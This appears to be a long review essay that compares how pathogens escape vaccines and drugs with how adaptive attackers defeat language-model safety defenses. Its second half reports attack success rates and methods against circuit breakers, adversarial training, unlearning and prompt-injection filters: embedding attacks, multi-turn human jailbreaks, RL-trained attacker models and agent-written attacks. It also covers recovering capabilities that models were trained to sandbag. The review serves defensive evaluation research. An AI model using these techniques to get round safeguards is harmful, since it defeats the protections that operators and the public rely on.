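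A mutant can also replace the original and still die out. If each infection with the original causes 1.2 more in an unprotected population, a mutant that causes 20% fewer leads to 0.96, so the outbreak shrinks even as the mutant replaces the original. If the original causes 1.8, a common estimate for influenza, the mutant causes 1.44 and the outbreak grows.

Because p and e multiply, weak protection in many hosts can favor escape more than strong protection in a few. A drug that blocks 95% of spread in 5% of hosts gives p × e of about 0.05, while a vaccine that blocks 30% in 90% of hosts gives 0.27. *Targeting Imperfect Vaccines against Drug-Resistance Determinants* (Joice and Lipsitch, 2013) proposes using this effect by aiming vaccines at the proteins that make bacteria resistant to drugs, so that vaccination favors strains the drugs can still kill.

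### Escape from antibodies and T cells

Influenza is the standard example of repeated escape. Antibodies against its main surface protein bind to regions of about 60 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In *Vaccination accelerates the race of influenza virus against collective immunity*, Rouzine (2026) explains that these regions can change with little harm to the virus. The part that attaches to human cells can't change as freely, but antibodies have trouble reaching it because it sits in a cavity between the variable regions. According to Greaney and colleagues, the antibody response to influenza concentrates on so few targets that a single mutation can weaken it tenfold. In the two formulas, k is close to 1 and c is close to 0. The antibody targets change by about 2.6 amino acids a year, a process called antigenic drift.

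Immunity from past infections is enough to drive drift, even without vaccines. Whether vaccination speeds it up is disputed. Vaccines reduce transmission, which should slow evolution, but they also add to the immunity that a new variant can benefit from escaping. Earlier models, which followed one site in the genome, found that vaccination slows evolution overall. Rouzine's model, which follows many sites evolving together, predicts that vaccination speeds up evolution and may even increase infections, unless the vaccine produces broader immunity than infection does or targets strains the virus is expected to evolve into. That model was fitted to only one type of influenza. As of 2022, Day and colleagues had found no documented case in which vaccine-driven evolution raised the overall amount of disease.

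Hepatitis B shows that a mutant can arise easily without spreading widely. In *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*, Kennedy and Read (2017) note that the vaccine's protection depends almost entirely on one target of nine amino acids, and that any of several single-letter changes in the virus's genes is enough to escape it. An early trial found the virus in 44 vaccinated people. Among the infections the researchers traced, transmission to vaccinated people was associated with changes to the target.

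However, *Why the evolution of vaccine resistance is less of a concern* (Kennedy and Read, 2018) reports that the mutants' numbers are stable or falling in vaccinated populations. One explanation is that escape greatly reduces the virus's growth or transmission. Another is that a mutant can avoid one host's antibodies but not the next host's. Consistent with this, one suspected escape mutant caused disease in unvaccinated chimpanzees but couldn't infect vaccinated ones. Most of the mutants come from newborns of infected mothers or from liver transplant patients, who had the virus before the vaccine produced any immunity.

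The best measurements of how much escape weakens a pathogen come from HIV. Researchers first showed in 1991 that HIV escapes from T cells, according to *Antibody-Dependent Cellular Cytotoxicity and NK Cell-Driven Immune Escape in HIV Infection*. In *Variable Fitness Impact of HIV-1 Escape Mutations*, researchers followed one patient from the start of infection, put each escape mutation into an otherwise unchanged virus, and grew it in competition with the original. Nine mutations appeared in the virus's outer envelope within a year, and only one of them slowed growth. Four mutations in p24, a protein of the inner core, took nearly two years to appear and significantly reduced growth.

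T cells recognize fragments of the virus only when molecules called HLA display them, and people have different HLA types. When the virus passes to someone with a different type, the T cells that selected for an escape mutation are often missing. The mutation then no longer provides the benefit p × e but still reduces the virus's fitness by c, so the original sequence should return. It often does, and researchers have treated this reversal as the clearest sign that escape reduces fitness.

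The evidence is mixed, though. *Newly Exerted T Cell Pressures on Mutated Epitopes following Transmission* describes new hosts whose T cells recognize the mutated fragment, which would favor a return to the original sequence even if the mutation did not weaken the virus. *Molecular Evolution of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Type 1 upon Transmission* followed five people infected by someone with different HLA types and found that reversals and new mutations contributed equally to the virus's early changes, whereas an earlier study had found mostly reversals.

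The virus can also regain the fitness it loses by escaping. One well-studied escape mutation in a core protein greatly reduces fitness by itself, but a second mutation elsewhere in the protein restores almost all of it. *Role of HLA Adaptation in HIV Evolution* reports that the pair doesn't seem to revert in new hosts. In the patient whose virus researchers tested by competition, one of the most harmful core mutations was replaced by another that let the virus escape with no loss of fitness. A high c measured early in an infection may therefore be temporary, provided the virus survives long enough to acquire a mutation that repairs the damage.

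SARS-CoV-2 escaped antibody drugs in the simplest way, by changing the site they bind. A monoclonal antibody drug consists of many copies of one antibody, so it attacks one target. Bamlanivimab bound the virus's spike protein partly through electrical attraction to the amino acid at position 484. Variants such as Omicron have a different amino acid there, so the attraction is lost and the drug no longer binds. Bamlanivimab lost its emergency authorization in the United States.

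### Predicting escape with EVEscape

If escape depends on a few conditions that scientists can estimate separately, it should be partly predictable. Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*. Their model, EVEscape, scores a mutation by multiplying three probabilities:

escape = fitness × accessibility × dissimilarity

- Fitness is the chance that the virus still works. A neural network estimates it from the sequences of related viral proteins, having learned which combinations of amino acids evolution has kept.
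- Accessibility is the chance that antibodies can reach the site. It comes from the protein's three-dimensional shape, and is high for sites that stick out or move around.
- Dissimilarity is the chance that the change disrupts binding. It rises with the difference in electric charge and in attraction to water between the old amino acid and the new one.

Because the three scores are multiplied, a mutation has to do reasonably well on all of them. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 give a product of about 0.04, while 0.5 on each gives 0.125, about three times as high. Even a mutation that is certain to stop the antibody from binding doesn't help the virus if it also stops the virus from entering cells.

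Thadani and colleagues trained the model only on coronavirus sequences from before January 2020. They then took the top tenth of its predictions for the part of the spike that attaches to human cells and checked how many had appeared more than 100 times in a global database of virus sequences. The share rose from 3% by December 2020 to 50% by May 2023, compared with 46% for laboratory experiments that used antibodies and blood samples collected up to 17 months into the pandemic, and 24% for an earlier computer model. The model ranked half of all possible changes at position 484, including those that defeat bamlanivimab, in the top 2% for the whole spike.

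Comparing the full model with the fitness score alone helps separate escape from ordinary variation. The fitness score was better at identifying mutations that stayed fairly rare, probably because many of these are harmless changes with no effect on antibodies. The full model did well on mutations that became common, and its top predictions included 66% of the most frequent ones. This is what we would expect if a virus can tolerate many changes but immunity determines which of them become common.

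EVEscape scores mutations one at a time, so it can't estimate how likely a virus is to acquire several. Half of the mutations it ranked highest hadn't appeared after more than three years. But the result means researchers can predict many of the mutations that could help a virus escape immunity before anyone has antibodies against it.

### Why is drug resistance common and vaccine resistance rare?

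Pathogens gain a strong advantage by escaping either drugs or vaccines, but they have escaped drugs more often. Within six years of penicillin's introduction, most samples of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant to it, and most other drugs have fared similarly. Most human vaccines, however, still work after decades. Smallpox vaccination eradicated the virus before it evolved any way to spread among vaccinated people.

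Kennedy and Read argue in their 2017 paper that pathogens evolve resistance to vaccines less readily than to drugs because vaccines act early and lead the immune system to attack many targets. The difference between bacteria and viruses doesn't explain the contrast, since viruses such as influenza and HIV quickly evolve resistance to drugs.

Doctors usually give a drug once a patient is ill, when the pathogen population is already huge and varied, whereas a vaccine prepares the immune system before the pathogen arrives. This keeps the pathogen population smaller, which lowers N in the first formula. In monkeys, measles vaccination reduces the amount of virus at least a thousandfold, and in rodents, tuberculosis vaccination reduces peak bacterial numbers by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

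Acting early also makes it harder for resistant strains to spread. When treatment begins late, the patient is already infectious, so a slightly resistant strain that survives a few extra days can infect other people during that time. If immunity keeps the pathogen far below the level needed for transmission, a slightly resistant strain still stays below that level. Partial escape then doesn't help the pathogen spread, so it can no longer reach full escape through a series of easy steps.

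Comparing two uses of the HIV drug zidovudine comes close to a controlled test of timing. The virus routinely became resistant when doctors gave infected patients zidovudine alone, but the drug cut health workers' risk of infection fivefold when they took it soon after an accidental exposure. Early use isn't always safer, though, because giving a drug to many healthy people helps resistant strains spread if they are already circulating.

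The number of targets matters both within a host and between hosts. Within a host, a vaccine works like a combination of drugs, because a mutant has to avoid many antibodies at once. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has around 100 distinct antibodies against the toxin. Other people have different antibodies, so a mutant that escapes in one vaccinated person may fail in the next. In the second formula, p is then the share of hosts in which the escape works. If 90% of hosts are protected but a mutant escapes in only a tenth of those, p falls from 0.9 to 0.09, and p × e falls from 0.81 to 0.081. With a penalty of 0.2 for the escape mutation, the mutant can't spread.

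Laboratory experiments support the idea that immunity is harder to escape when it has several targets. Influenza readily escapes single antibodies, but does so much less often when researchers apply several together. SIV, the monkey relative of HIV, quickly escaped in macaques whose T cells mostly recognized it in the same way, but not in those with more varied T cells. Measles and polio viruses also escape single antibodies in the laboratory, although neither has escaped its vaccine. These viruses can evidently change individual targets, so the vaccines' protection must come partly from the number of targets.

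Selection bias could account for some of the contrast. Vaccines are licensed only if they work, and scientists have struggled to make them for highly variable pathogens such as HIV and hepatitis C. Kennedy and Read accept that this bias may exist, but suggest that it would work through the same two features, since vaccines that lacked them would fail in trials. That is plausible, but it also means that the good record of licensed vaccines leaves out candidates that failed against their pathogens before launch.

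### Measles, Marek's disease and other tests

In *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, Kennedy and Read (2020) added a third feature, protection against every type of the pathogen in circulation. They wrote that in every documented case of vaccine resistance, the vaccine lacked at least one of the three features.

Measles has difficulty escaping antibodies because they bind to it at several sites. In an experiment described by Greaney and colleagues, Muñoz-Alía and colleagues altered the antibody targets on the protein that measles uses to attach to cells, one by one and in combination. They had to disrupt at least five before blood serum from immune people became much less effective against that protein. If each change arises independently with a probability of 10⁻⁵, a billion viruses would contain an average of 10⁻¹⁶ mutants with all five. Antibodies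 against a second surface protein would still neutralize such a mutant.

Clark and Sinn report that the mutants also lost the ability to bind one or both of the receptors through which measles enters cells. The virus needs one receptor to infect immune cells and cause disease, and the other to leave through the airways and spread. The vaccine is very secure because measles combines many targets, escape mutations that badly damage the virus, early protection and a single type. Because all four features occur together, measles is a poor test of which matters most.

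*Antigenic drift defines a new D4 subgenotype of measles virus* (2017) offers some contrary evidence. It reported that serum pooled from 60 to 80 North American donors tended to be less effective against one subgroup of measles viruses. But weaker neutralization in the laboratory does not establish that the vaccine fails, and as of April 2026, Clark and Sinn knew of no measles virus that had escaped it. The number of genetic types in circulation had also fallen, from 18 in 2003 to two since 2021.

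Marek's disease, which causes tumors and paralysis in chickens, provides a test of whether early action matters because its vaccines didn't act early. They kept birds healthy but let the virus replicate and spread. Vaccination began in 1970, outbreaks in vaccinated flocks followed within a decade, and the virus eventually undermined two generations of vaccine. It also became deadlier. *Molecular epidemiology of Marek's disease virus in central Pennsylvania, USA* reports that the disease first appeared as a temporary paralysis in older birds, and that some strains now kill every unprotected bird in under ten days.

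The vaccines probably made this possible by reducing the penalty for killing the host. A virus that kills its host within days normally loses most of its chances to spread. *The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions* explains that a "leaky" vaccine, which prevents illness but not transmission, removes that penalty by keeping the host alive. Strains too deadly to persist in an unvaccinated flock can then circulate in a vaccinated one. In the simple model, the penalty, c, was the same in every host. Here it is high in unvaccinated birds and low in vaccinated ones, and the evolved strains transmit better from vaccinated birds. The genetic change may be small. *Distinct polymorphisms in a single herpesvirus gene are capable of enhancing virulence* found that variants of one viral gene can both make the virus more dangerous and help it resist vaccines.

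Vaccination remained worthwhile even in this case. In their 2018 review, Kennedy and Read report that vaccinated birds infected with the evolved virus do better than unvaccinated birds infected with the older one, and that US poultry losses linked to the disease have kept falling. *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?* adds that nobody has reported a similar effect on virulence from any human vaccine, including imperfect ones such as the influenza vaccine.

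Whooping cough allows a comparison within a single pathogen, the bacterium *Bordetella pertussis*. The original vaccine contained whole killed bacteria. Its replacement, the acellular vaccine, contains only a few of their proteins, usually including pertactin. After the switch, strains that don't make pertactin began to increase in several countries at the same time. Doctors find them more than twice as often in vaccinated patients as in unvaccinated ones. In mice infected with both kinds, strains without pertactin outcompete the others if the mice are vaccinated but are outcompeted if they aren't, as the second formula predicts when escape also has a disadvantage.

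Fewer targets led to escape, as Kennedy and Read would expect. But the acellular vaccine may also be worse at preventing infection and transmission, so the number of targets may not be the only cause. Another mutation helps the bacterium without hiding any target, by increasing production of a toxin that suppresses the immune response. Whooping cough has resurged in some vaccinated countries, but scientists disagree about whether evolution contributed or whether fading immunity and the way the disease spreads fully explain it. The vaccine still greatly reduces severe illness.

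The fish bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri* looked like a clear natural case of cross-resistance. The bacteria found in outbreaks among vaccinated trout and salmon had lost the flagellum, the tail they swim with. Four separate lineages had each lost it through a different single mutation in the same pathway. In 2017, Kennedy and Read took this to mean that a single mutation had defeated many immune mechanisms at once.

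A year later, the same researchers were more cautious in a review. By then it was clear that protection comes almost entirely from antibodies against the bacterium's cell wall, and strains without a flagellum don't necessarily have a different cell wall. Experiments on whether those strains resist the vaccine gave mixed results. In one, a commercial vaccine worked less well against a strain without a flagellum than against an ordinary strain, but the reverse was true of another vaccine. The fish case is therefore weak evidence for cross-resistance, though the arithmetic behind the idea is still correct.

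Cross-resistance can also link separate vaccines, so that they aren't independent obstacles to a virus. Kennedy and Read noted in 2020 that a large share of the COVID-19 vaccines in development used the same spike protein or part of it, so a virus that escaped one might escape many. Greaney and colleagues also worried about this shared target because the antibody response to coronaviruses is narrow, more like the response to influenza than to measles.

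HIV is the hardest setting for any combination treatment, because the virus population in the patient is already large and varied when treatment starts. It is too late to benefit from acting early, so success depends on the number of independent targets. Combinations of drugs largely prevent resistance in patients who take them consistently, whereas single drugs fail.

Researchers hope to do something similar with broadly neutralizing antibodies, which attack parts of HIV that vary little between strains. HIV can still evolve resistance to these antibodies rapidly. Kennedy and Read expect that how long vaccines based on them last will depend mainly on the number of targets. Consistent with this, SARS-CoV-2 evolved resistance to single antibodies in the laboratory much faster than to combinations. But two targets may still be too few. For k = 2, the calculation gives 0.1 double mutants in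 a population of a billion, which is low for one patient but not across thousands, and a patient whose virus already resists one of the two antibodies effectively starts at k = 1.

These cases fit the explanation, but Kennedy and Read already knew about most of them when they developed it. They also chose cases where resistance had evolved or where scientists strongly suspected it. Such cases can show that a missing feature usually accompanies resistance, but not how often a vaccine lacks a feature and keeps working anyway. The hepatitis B vaccine comes close to being an example, since it has one small target and still controls the disease wherever it is in regular use.

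### When strains the vaccine never covered take over

The bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, or pneumococcus, has more than 90 types, which differ in the sugar capsule around the cell. Many children carry it harmlessly in their noses and throats, but it sometimes causes serious illness, including invasive disease, in which it reaches normally sterile parts of the body such as the blood. The vaccine PCV7 protects against seven types. After its introduction, those seven declined and others increased. Biologists call this serotype replacement. It is easy to mistake for escape because in both cases vaccinated people end up carrying bacteria that the vaccine doesn't stop.

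Replacement requires no new mutation. The uncovered types existed before the vaccine and spread because their competitors had gone. Kennedy and Read therefore leave replacement out of their explanation. They compare it to *Clostridium difficile* infecting a patient after antibiotics clear another infection, where the treatment still works against its original target. The formula N × m^k doesn't apply because uncovered bacteria are already plentiful, and attacking more targets on the seven covered types wouldn't help. The remedy is to cover more types. A later vaccine, PCV13, added six and prevented 30,000 additional cases of invasive disease in its first three years of use.

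When a vaccine covers only some types of a pathogen, the other types can replace them, but they don't always. The damage from replacement depends on competition between the types. In many places, uncovered types of pneumococcus fully replaced the covered ones, so as many people carried the bacterium as before, though disease still fell. Vaccines against human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer, also cover only some types, but the uncovered types didn't increase and total infections fell.

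Pneumococcus also changed in a way that falls between replacement and escape. Bacteria can take up DNA from one another, and one of the types that PCV7 covered acquired the capsule genes of a type that the vaccine didn't cover. The vaccine's antibodies all attack the capsule, so one exchange of DNA removed all their targets. This is a stronger example of cross-resistance than the fish bacterium. Uncovered strains can therefore both replace covered ones and supply them with an escape that would otherwise have taken many separate mutations.

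## Have adaptive attackers got past these defenses?

Yes, adaptive attackers have repeatedly got past these defenses. Between July 2024 and October 2025, four teams got past circuit breakers, two of them without seeing the model's weights. Their success rates range from 23% to 100%, and the differences depend as much on the attackers' access and number of attempts as on the defense. The most informative results come from researchers who also ran the same attack on an unprotected model, which shows how much protection the defense still gave. That ranged from none to almost complete, depending on the attack and the defense.

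### Attacking the numbers instead of the words

In Zou and colleagues' own tests, the embedding attack, which feeds the model arbitrary numbers in place of words, succeeded against circuit breakers 15.7% of the time on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought these low rates suggested a weak attack rather than a strong defense, because research on other kinds of model had led them to expect an attack with this much freedom to succeed every time.

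They made three changes to the attack and tuned none of them. Two affected how the search for numbers began and proceeded, and raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama without extra computation. The third was to generate 20 answers to each request during the attack and count a success if any of them was harmful. That brought the success rate to 100% on both models.

Counting only the best of 20 answers can greatly raise the measured success rate. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The real answers weren't independent, because the attack kept improving between them. Counting this way is fair if the attacker can recognize a good answer, since one is enough. But Zou and colleagues measured something different, and the like-for-like increase on Llama was from 9.6% to 51.7%.

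The same attack reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the defense didn't protect against this attack, but it wasn't unusually fragile either. Schwinn and Geisler make the same point and call the attack unrealistic for commercial models. They recommend using it to check other people's evaluations, because if a defense appears to withstand an attacker with unlimited freedom over the input, the test is probably flawed.

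The threat is real for models with public weights, although having the weights doesn't guarantee success. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. On a model with only this password lock, a fixed edit to the internal activity recovered 99% of the hidden ability. On models that also had circuit-breaker training, the same edit recovered nothing, and no other method tested, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. According to the paper, embedding attacks do break circuit breakers, but they run a new search for each input. Circuit breakers seem to resist a single edit meant for all inputs much better than they resist these separate searches. The models in this study were trained to hide abilities rather than refuse harmful requests, so the result may not carry over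 to jailbreaks.

### Professional testers in a chat window

Most attackers don't have the model's weights. According to Xu and colleagues, most published jailbreaks are ordinary prompts that need only the access any user has. Li, Han and colleagues tested four defenses under those conditions in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (August 2024). They hired professional testers, most of whom had already probed at least three leading models before release, to attack the defenses through a chat window.

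Each tester had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer to one of 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch. If a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another tester tried. A success counted only if an automated judge also agreed with the human reviewers.

All four defenses protected versions of Llama-3-8B. Two of them, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, were introduced earlier. Cygnet is a closed model from Gray Swan that also uses circuit breaking. DERTA works on text alone and trains the model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the three open models and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded.

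| Defense | Acts on | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers | Average time of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Representations | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| Cygnet | Representations | 0% (developers' figure) | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |
| Latent adversarial training | Representations | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | Text | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |

Cygnet's 0% attack success rate comes from its developers' tests and excludes an embedding attack that succeeded 7.9% of the time. Li and colleagues tested Cygnet through a programming interface that let a conversation continue after the circuit breaker triggered, whereas the public chat page ended it. Their 70.4% success rate includes only jailbreaks that worked before the circuit breaker triggered. Including those that worked afterward would raise it to 77.5%.

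The average times are nearly the same for all four defenses, but they cover only the successes. We can roughly estimate the full effort by adding the time that testers spent on failures. If every failure used up one 30-minute attempt, then:

tester time per success = average time of a success + 30 × (failures / successes)

For circuit breakers, this gives 13.9 + 30 × (48.3/51.7), or about 42 minutes, compared with 29 for Cygnet, 27 for latent adversarial training and 17 for DERTA. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, since some requests went to more than one tester. On this estimate, getting a harmful answer took about two and a half times as long with circuit breakers as with DERTA, though 42 minutes is still not long for someone who wants one particular answer.

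The automated attacks and the human testers worked under different conditions, so the jump from 8.3% to 51.7% doesn't isolate the difference between machines and people. The automated attacks each had a single message, while the testers could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes took more than one turn. Two of the automated attacks also had access to the model's weights, which the testers didn't. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the rates directly for these reasons, and add that human testing costs orders of magnitude more. Other features of the study probably made the human rates too low. The testers' successes had to pass a stricter review, and the testers had 240 requests to work through, while a real attacker could spend days on one.

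A bigger gap is that Li and colleagues didn't have the testers attack an unprotected Llama-3-8B. Without that baseline, the study shows that people can beat these defenses but not how much the defenses slowed them down. The testers' comments are the only clue, and they conflict. One who had used the ordinary model found the version with latent adversarial training only slightly harder to break, while another thought it definitely harder than most models. They agreed more about how the defenses affected ordinary use. One reported that the circuit-breaker model could produce gibberish when asked a general question about what doctors do, and another wouldn't have wanted to use any of the protected models.

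Li and colleagues also tested RMU, the method for removing hazardous knowledge. They turned 43 multiple-choice biosecurity questions into open-ended ones and asked the testers to get correct answers from a model that had supposedly lost the knowledge. Half an hour was too short, so they removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. The testers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, so RMU had left at least some of the knowledge in place.

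The success rate was still lower than for any of the other four defenses, so testers recovered answers to at most 22 of the 43 questions. Each recovered answer therefore took more than ten hours of testers' time on average, compared with less than an hour for a harmful answer from the other models. Part of the difference must come from the testers, who had no technical training in biosecurity and couldn't easily tell what to ask for. An expert might be much faster but would also need the answers less.

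### Automated attacks that learn from the replies

Human attackers are expensive, so it matters whether software can also get past these defenses. Early automated attacks rarely did. The standard suffix attack, which searches for a string of tokens to add to a request, succeeded against circuit breakers about 2% of the time. In February 2025, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues argued in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that this attack was poorly aimed because it optimized for the same fixed target on every model, and a model can fail to reach that target without being robust. Their version adapts its objective to the answers each model gives.

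This attack raised the success rate against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers from 2% to 23% on 200 HarmBench requests, with white-box access and one run per request. The 50% in the paper's summary covers only requests for which the team had already got harmful answers from the unprotected model, and the attack started from those answers. When the team produced the starting points with a different method, the attack reached 48% without that restriction.

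Geisler and colleagues also attacked the unprotected model. The new attack succeeded on 73% of requests, up from 35%, and on 81% with the better starting points. So circuit breakers still prevented about two-thirds of the successes without those starting points (23% against 73%) and about two-fifths with them (48% against 81%). The protected model also tended to stutter late in its answers, which could make some of the "successes" less useful than the judge's ratings suggest.

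The better attack takes longer. On a high-end graphics card, each of its 500 steps takes 2.6 to 13.2 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for the standard attack. Each request therefore takes between 22 minutes and almost two hours, up from 11 minutes. These timings are for the unprotected model, and the longest are for long, harmful answers.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate on HarmBench against circuit breakers, with less access to the model. Their attacker was a language model without safety training. It received the protected model's replies and token probabilities, along with the part of the circuit-breakers paper that explains the method, but not the model's weights or representations. For each request it made 160 attempts, in 32 sessions of five, while reinforcement learning updated it to favor whatever had worked. The researchers checked the successes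 by hand.

Gradients are the main advantage of white-box access, but they are a poor guide to changing text, because changing a single word can change a model's behavior abruptly. This helps explain why an attacker with less access did better than one with the weights. Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work with text directly.

The best evidence on the other side is from May 2026. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, start with pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain harmful request and a jailbreak version of it. They train the model so that its representations of the jailbreak match the original model's representations of the plain request:

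loss = sum of ‖new(jailbreak) − original(plain)‖²

The sum covers every layer and the last few tokens (typically about six) before the model starts to answer. If the original model represents the plain request as (3, 4) and the jailbreak as (1, 2), the loss starts at 2² + 2² = 8 and reaches zero only when the two representations match. This method pulls harmful representations toward a specific place where the model already refuses, whereas circuit breakers only push them away.

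Shah and colleagues then trained an attacker against each of five protected models. Like the one Nasr and colleagues used, each attacker was trained by reinforcement learning and had access to its earlier attempts, the replies and their scores. The attackers succeeded almost every time on all five unprotected models, but almost never on three of the protected ones. Protecting each model took only about 100 pairs of prompts.

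This is a far better result than circuit breakers achieved against a similar kind of attack, but it is not settled. Shah and colleagues tested their own defense, using an attacker built on a fairly small model (7 billion parameters), and they tried no gradient-based attacks. They also showed that someone with the weights could undo much of the protection. Subtracting a single direction from one model's representations made it comply with most jailbreaks. Derya and Sunar also tested their own defense, a replacement for the detector JBShield, and report that it held a fully informed attacker to a 7% success rate.

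### Are other kinds of defense any better?

If attackers can beat defenses that act on a model's representations, a developer might prefer to rely on prompts, filters or ordinary safety training. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses of four kinds, and only one of the twelve, circuit breakers, acted on representations. Many of the others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for a user.

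| Kind of defense | Defenses | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% to 99% |
| Extra training | Circuit breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% to 94% |
| Hidden checks the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; every attempt bypassed Data Sentinel |

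Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates in the table aren't comparable, because the defenses faced different tasks and different attacks. Circuit breakers share the highest rate but aren't necessarily the weakest defense. The underlying model can also matter more than the defense. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt, failed 99% of the time on Gemini-2.5 Pro but 47% on GPT-5 Mini. The table gives the Gemini figures for all the filters.

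The lowest rate was PIGuard's 71%, but with that filter in place, Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% with no defense. The filter also raised the attacker's median number of tries before the first success from 13 to 46.

Nasr and colleagues argue that the trained defenses failed because they overfit to the known attacks used in training and don't protect against new ones. That is plausible for StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which learn from examples of injected instructions, but it doesn't fit circuit breakers well, because their training included no attacks. Circuit breakers may have failed instead because harmful answers don't always pass through the representations that the training disabled.

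Fairer comparisons test defenses on the same model against the same attackers, and two studies come close to this. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the text-based defense did worst, by a wide margin against automated attacks and a smaller one against human attackers. But the tests included only one text-based defense, and the defenses also differed in ways other than what they act on.

In a cleaner test, Shah and colleagues trained each of their five models twice on the same pairs of prompts, once to match representations and once to match the original model's written answers. Matching representations worked better against the adaptive jailbreak attacker on most of the models, and about equally well on one.

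Their prompt injection results were more mixed. Neither method resisted the attacks well on one model, and matching answers worked better on another but reduced its ordinary performance. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the ranking depended on the attack. Static attacks from one benchmark succeeded 29.6% of the time when training had matched representations and 4.4% of the time when it had matched answers. Against the adaptive attacker, the success rates were 37.0% for matching representations and 57.4% for matching answers, so a developer who ran only the static test would have picked the weaker defense against adaptive attacks. An earlier study of models that don't reason at length before answering had found the two methods about equal, with a slight advantage for matching answers, so the benefit of matching representations may depend on the type of model.

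Filters and adversarial training also fail against attackers who have the weights. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new attack algorithms. The best got 80% of 40 weapons-related requests past OpenAI's open filter model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Against a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, agent-written attacks succeeded 100% of the time, up from 82%. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that defenses across the field leave some vulnerability to adaptive attacks, whether they work on outputs, representations or training.

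Determined attackers have got past representation-level defenses, as they have nearly all others, but in the closest comparisons these defenses usually did somewhat better than defenses trained on text. The evidence therefore doesn't support the idea that they are unusually easy to get around.

### The earlier experience with image classifiers

Security researchers had seen this before with image classifiers. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented several published defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Some of those defenses had made gradients useless for finding images that fooled the classifier, but the images still existed. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defenses that leading conferences had accepted.

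The embedding attack on circuit breakers fits this history closely. In both cases, the original test used a search that got stuck, which produces the same low attack success rate as a good defense. Most of the thirteen defenses had passed their designers' own adaptive tests, which is the main reason for caution about defenses that only their designers have tested.

Adversarial training gave image models real protection when developers searched for the most damaging changes during training, but only against the kinds of change they searched for. Latent adversarial training applies the same method to a language model's representations, and the testers still beat it on 75.4% of requests. The image results suggest that it often failed because the training covers small changes to a prompt's representations, and a long conversation can move them much further.

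Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and need more computing, than attacks on image defenses, which usually took a researcher some code and then very little computing. Nasr and colleagues therefore also ran a contest for human attackers, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, mostly against defenses that used prompts and filters. In the 29 scenarios where they could compare people with their automated search, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 tries per scenario. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

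A defense faces a severe test when hundreds of people compete for money to break it, or when a laboratory trains its own attacker. A defender could reasonably object that few real attackers will make that much effort. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defense shouldn't count as secure if someone with a cluster of graphics cards can break it in a day.

The right standard depends partly on whether one attacker's work helps the next. A jailbreak that works with any harmful request, like those people posted online in 2023, takes a lot of work to find, but anyone can then copy it without effort. The suffix attack on circuit breakers requires a new search for every request, so the work per request doesn't shrink as more people use it. A defense that leaves attackers only the second kind of attack provides some protection, even if it does very badly against unlimited effort.

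Developing attacks also takes less human effort now. The agents in *Claudini* ran without human help, and within 100 experiments their algorithms outperformed more than 30 published methods. The agents made most of their progress by recombining parts of existing attacks and adjusting the settings. They rarely invented anything, and they did far worse without the library of earlier methods.

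## What happens inside the model when an attack gets through?

Success rates don't show how an attack worked. An attack on a representation-level defense could work in two ways. It could change how the model represents content that the defense would normally recognize, as a virus changes the site where an antibody binds. Or it could reach a harmful answer through a region of representation space that the defense never covered, as pneumococcus types outside the vaccine spread without changing.

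Several teams have examined a model's activations during successful attacks, mostly on small open models. They found harmful text represented in regions that defenses treat as harmless, which suggests the defenses have a gap. But they also found that attacks that look dissimilar share some internal mechanisms, so the gap may be narrower than the variety of prompts suggests.

### Why one route or many decides the matter

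Consider three sets of points in representation space, at whichever layer the defense acts on:

- H contains the representations that later layers can turn into harmful text.
- R contains the representations an attacker can reach by typing.
- D contains the representations that the defense disrupts or flags.

An attack exists if any point lies in both H and R but outside D. If H is one compact region, a defender can find it from examples and cover all of it. No attack can then get through, because a prompt that avoids the region doesn't produce harmful text.

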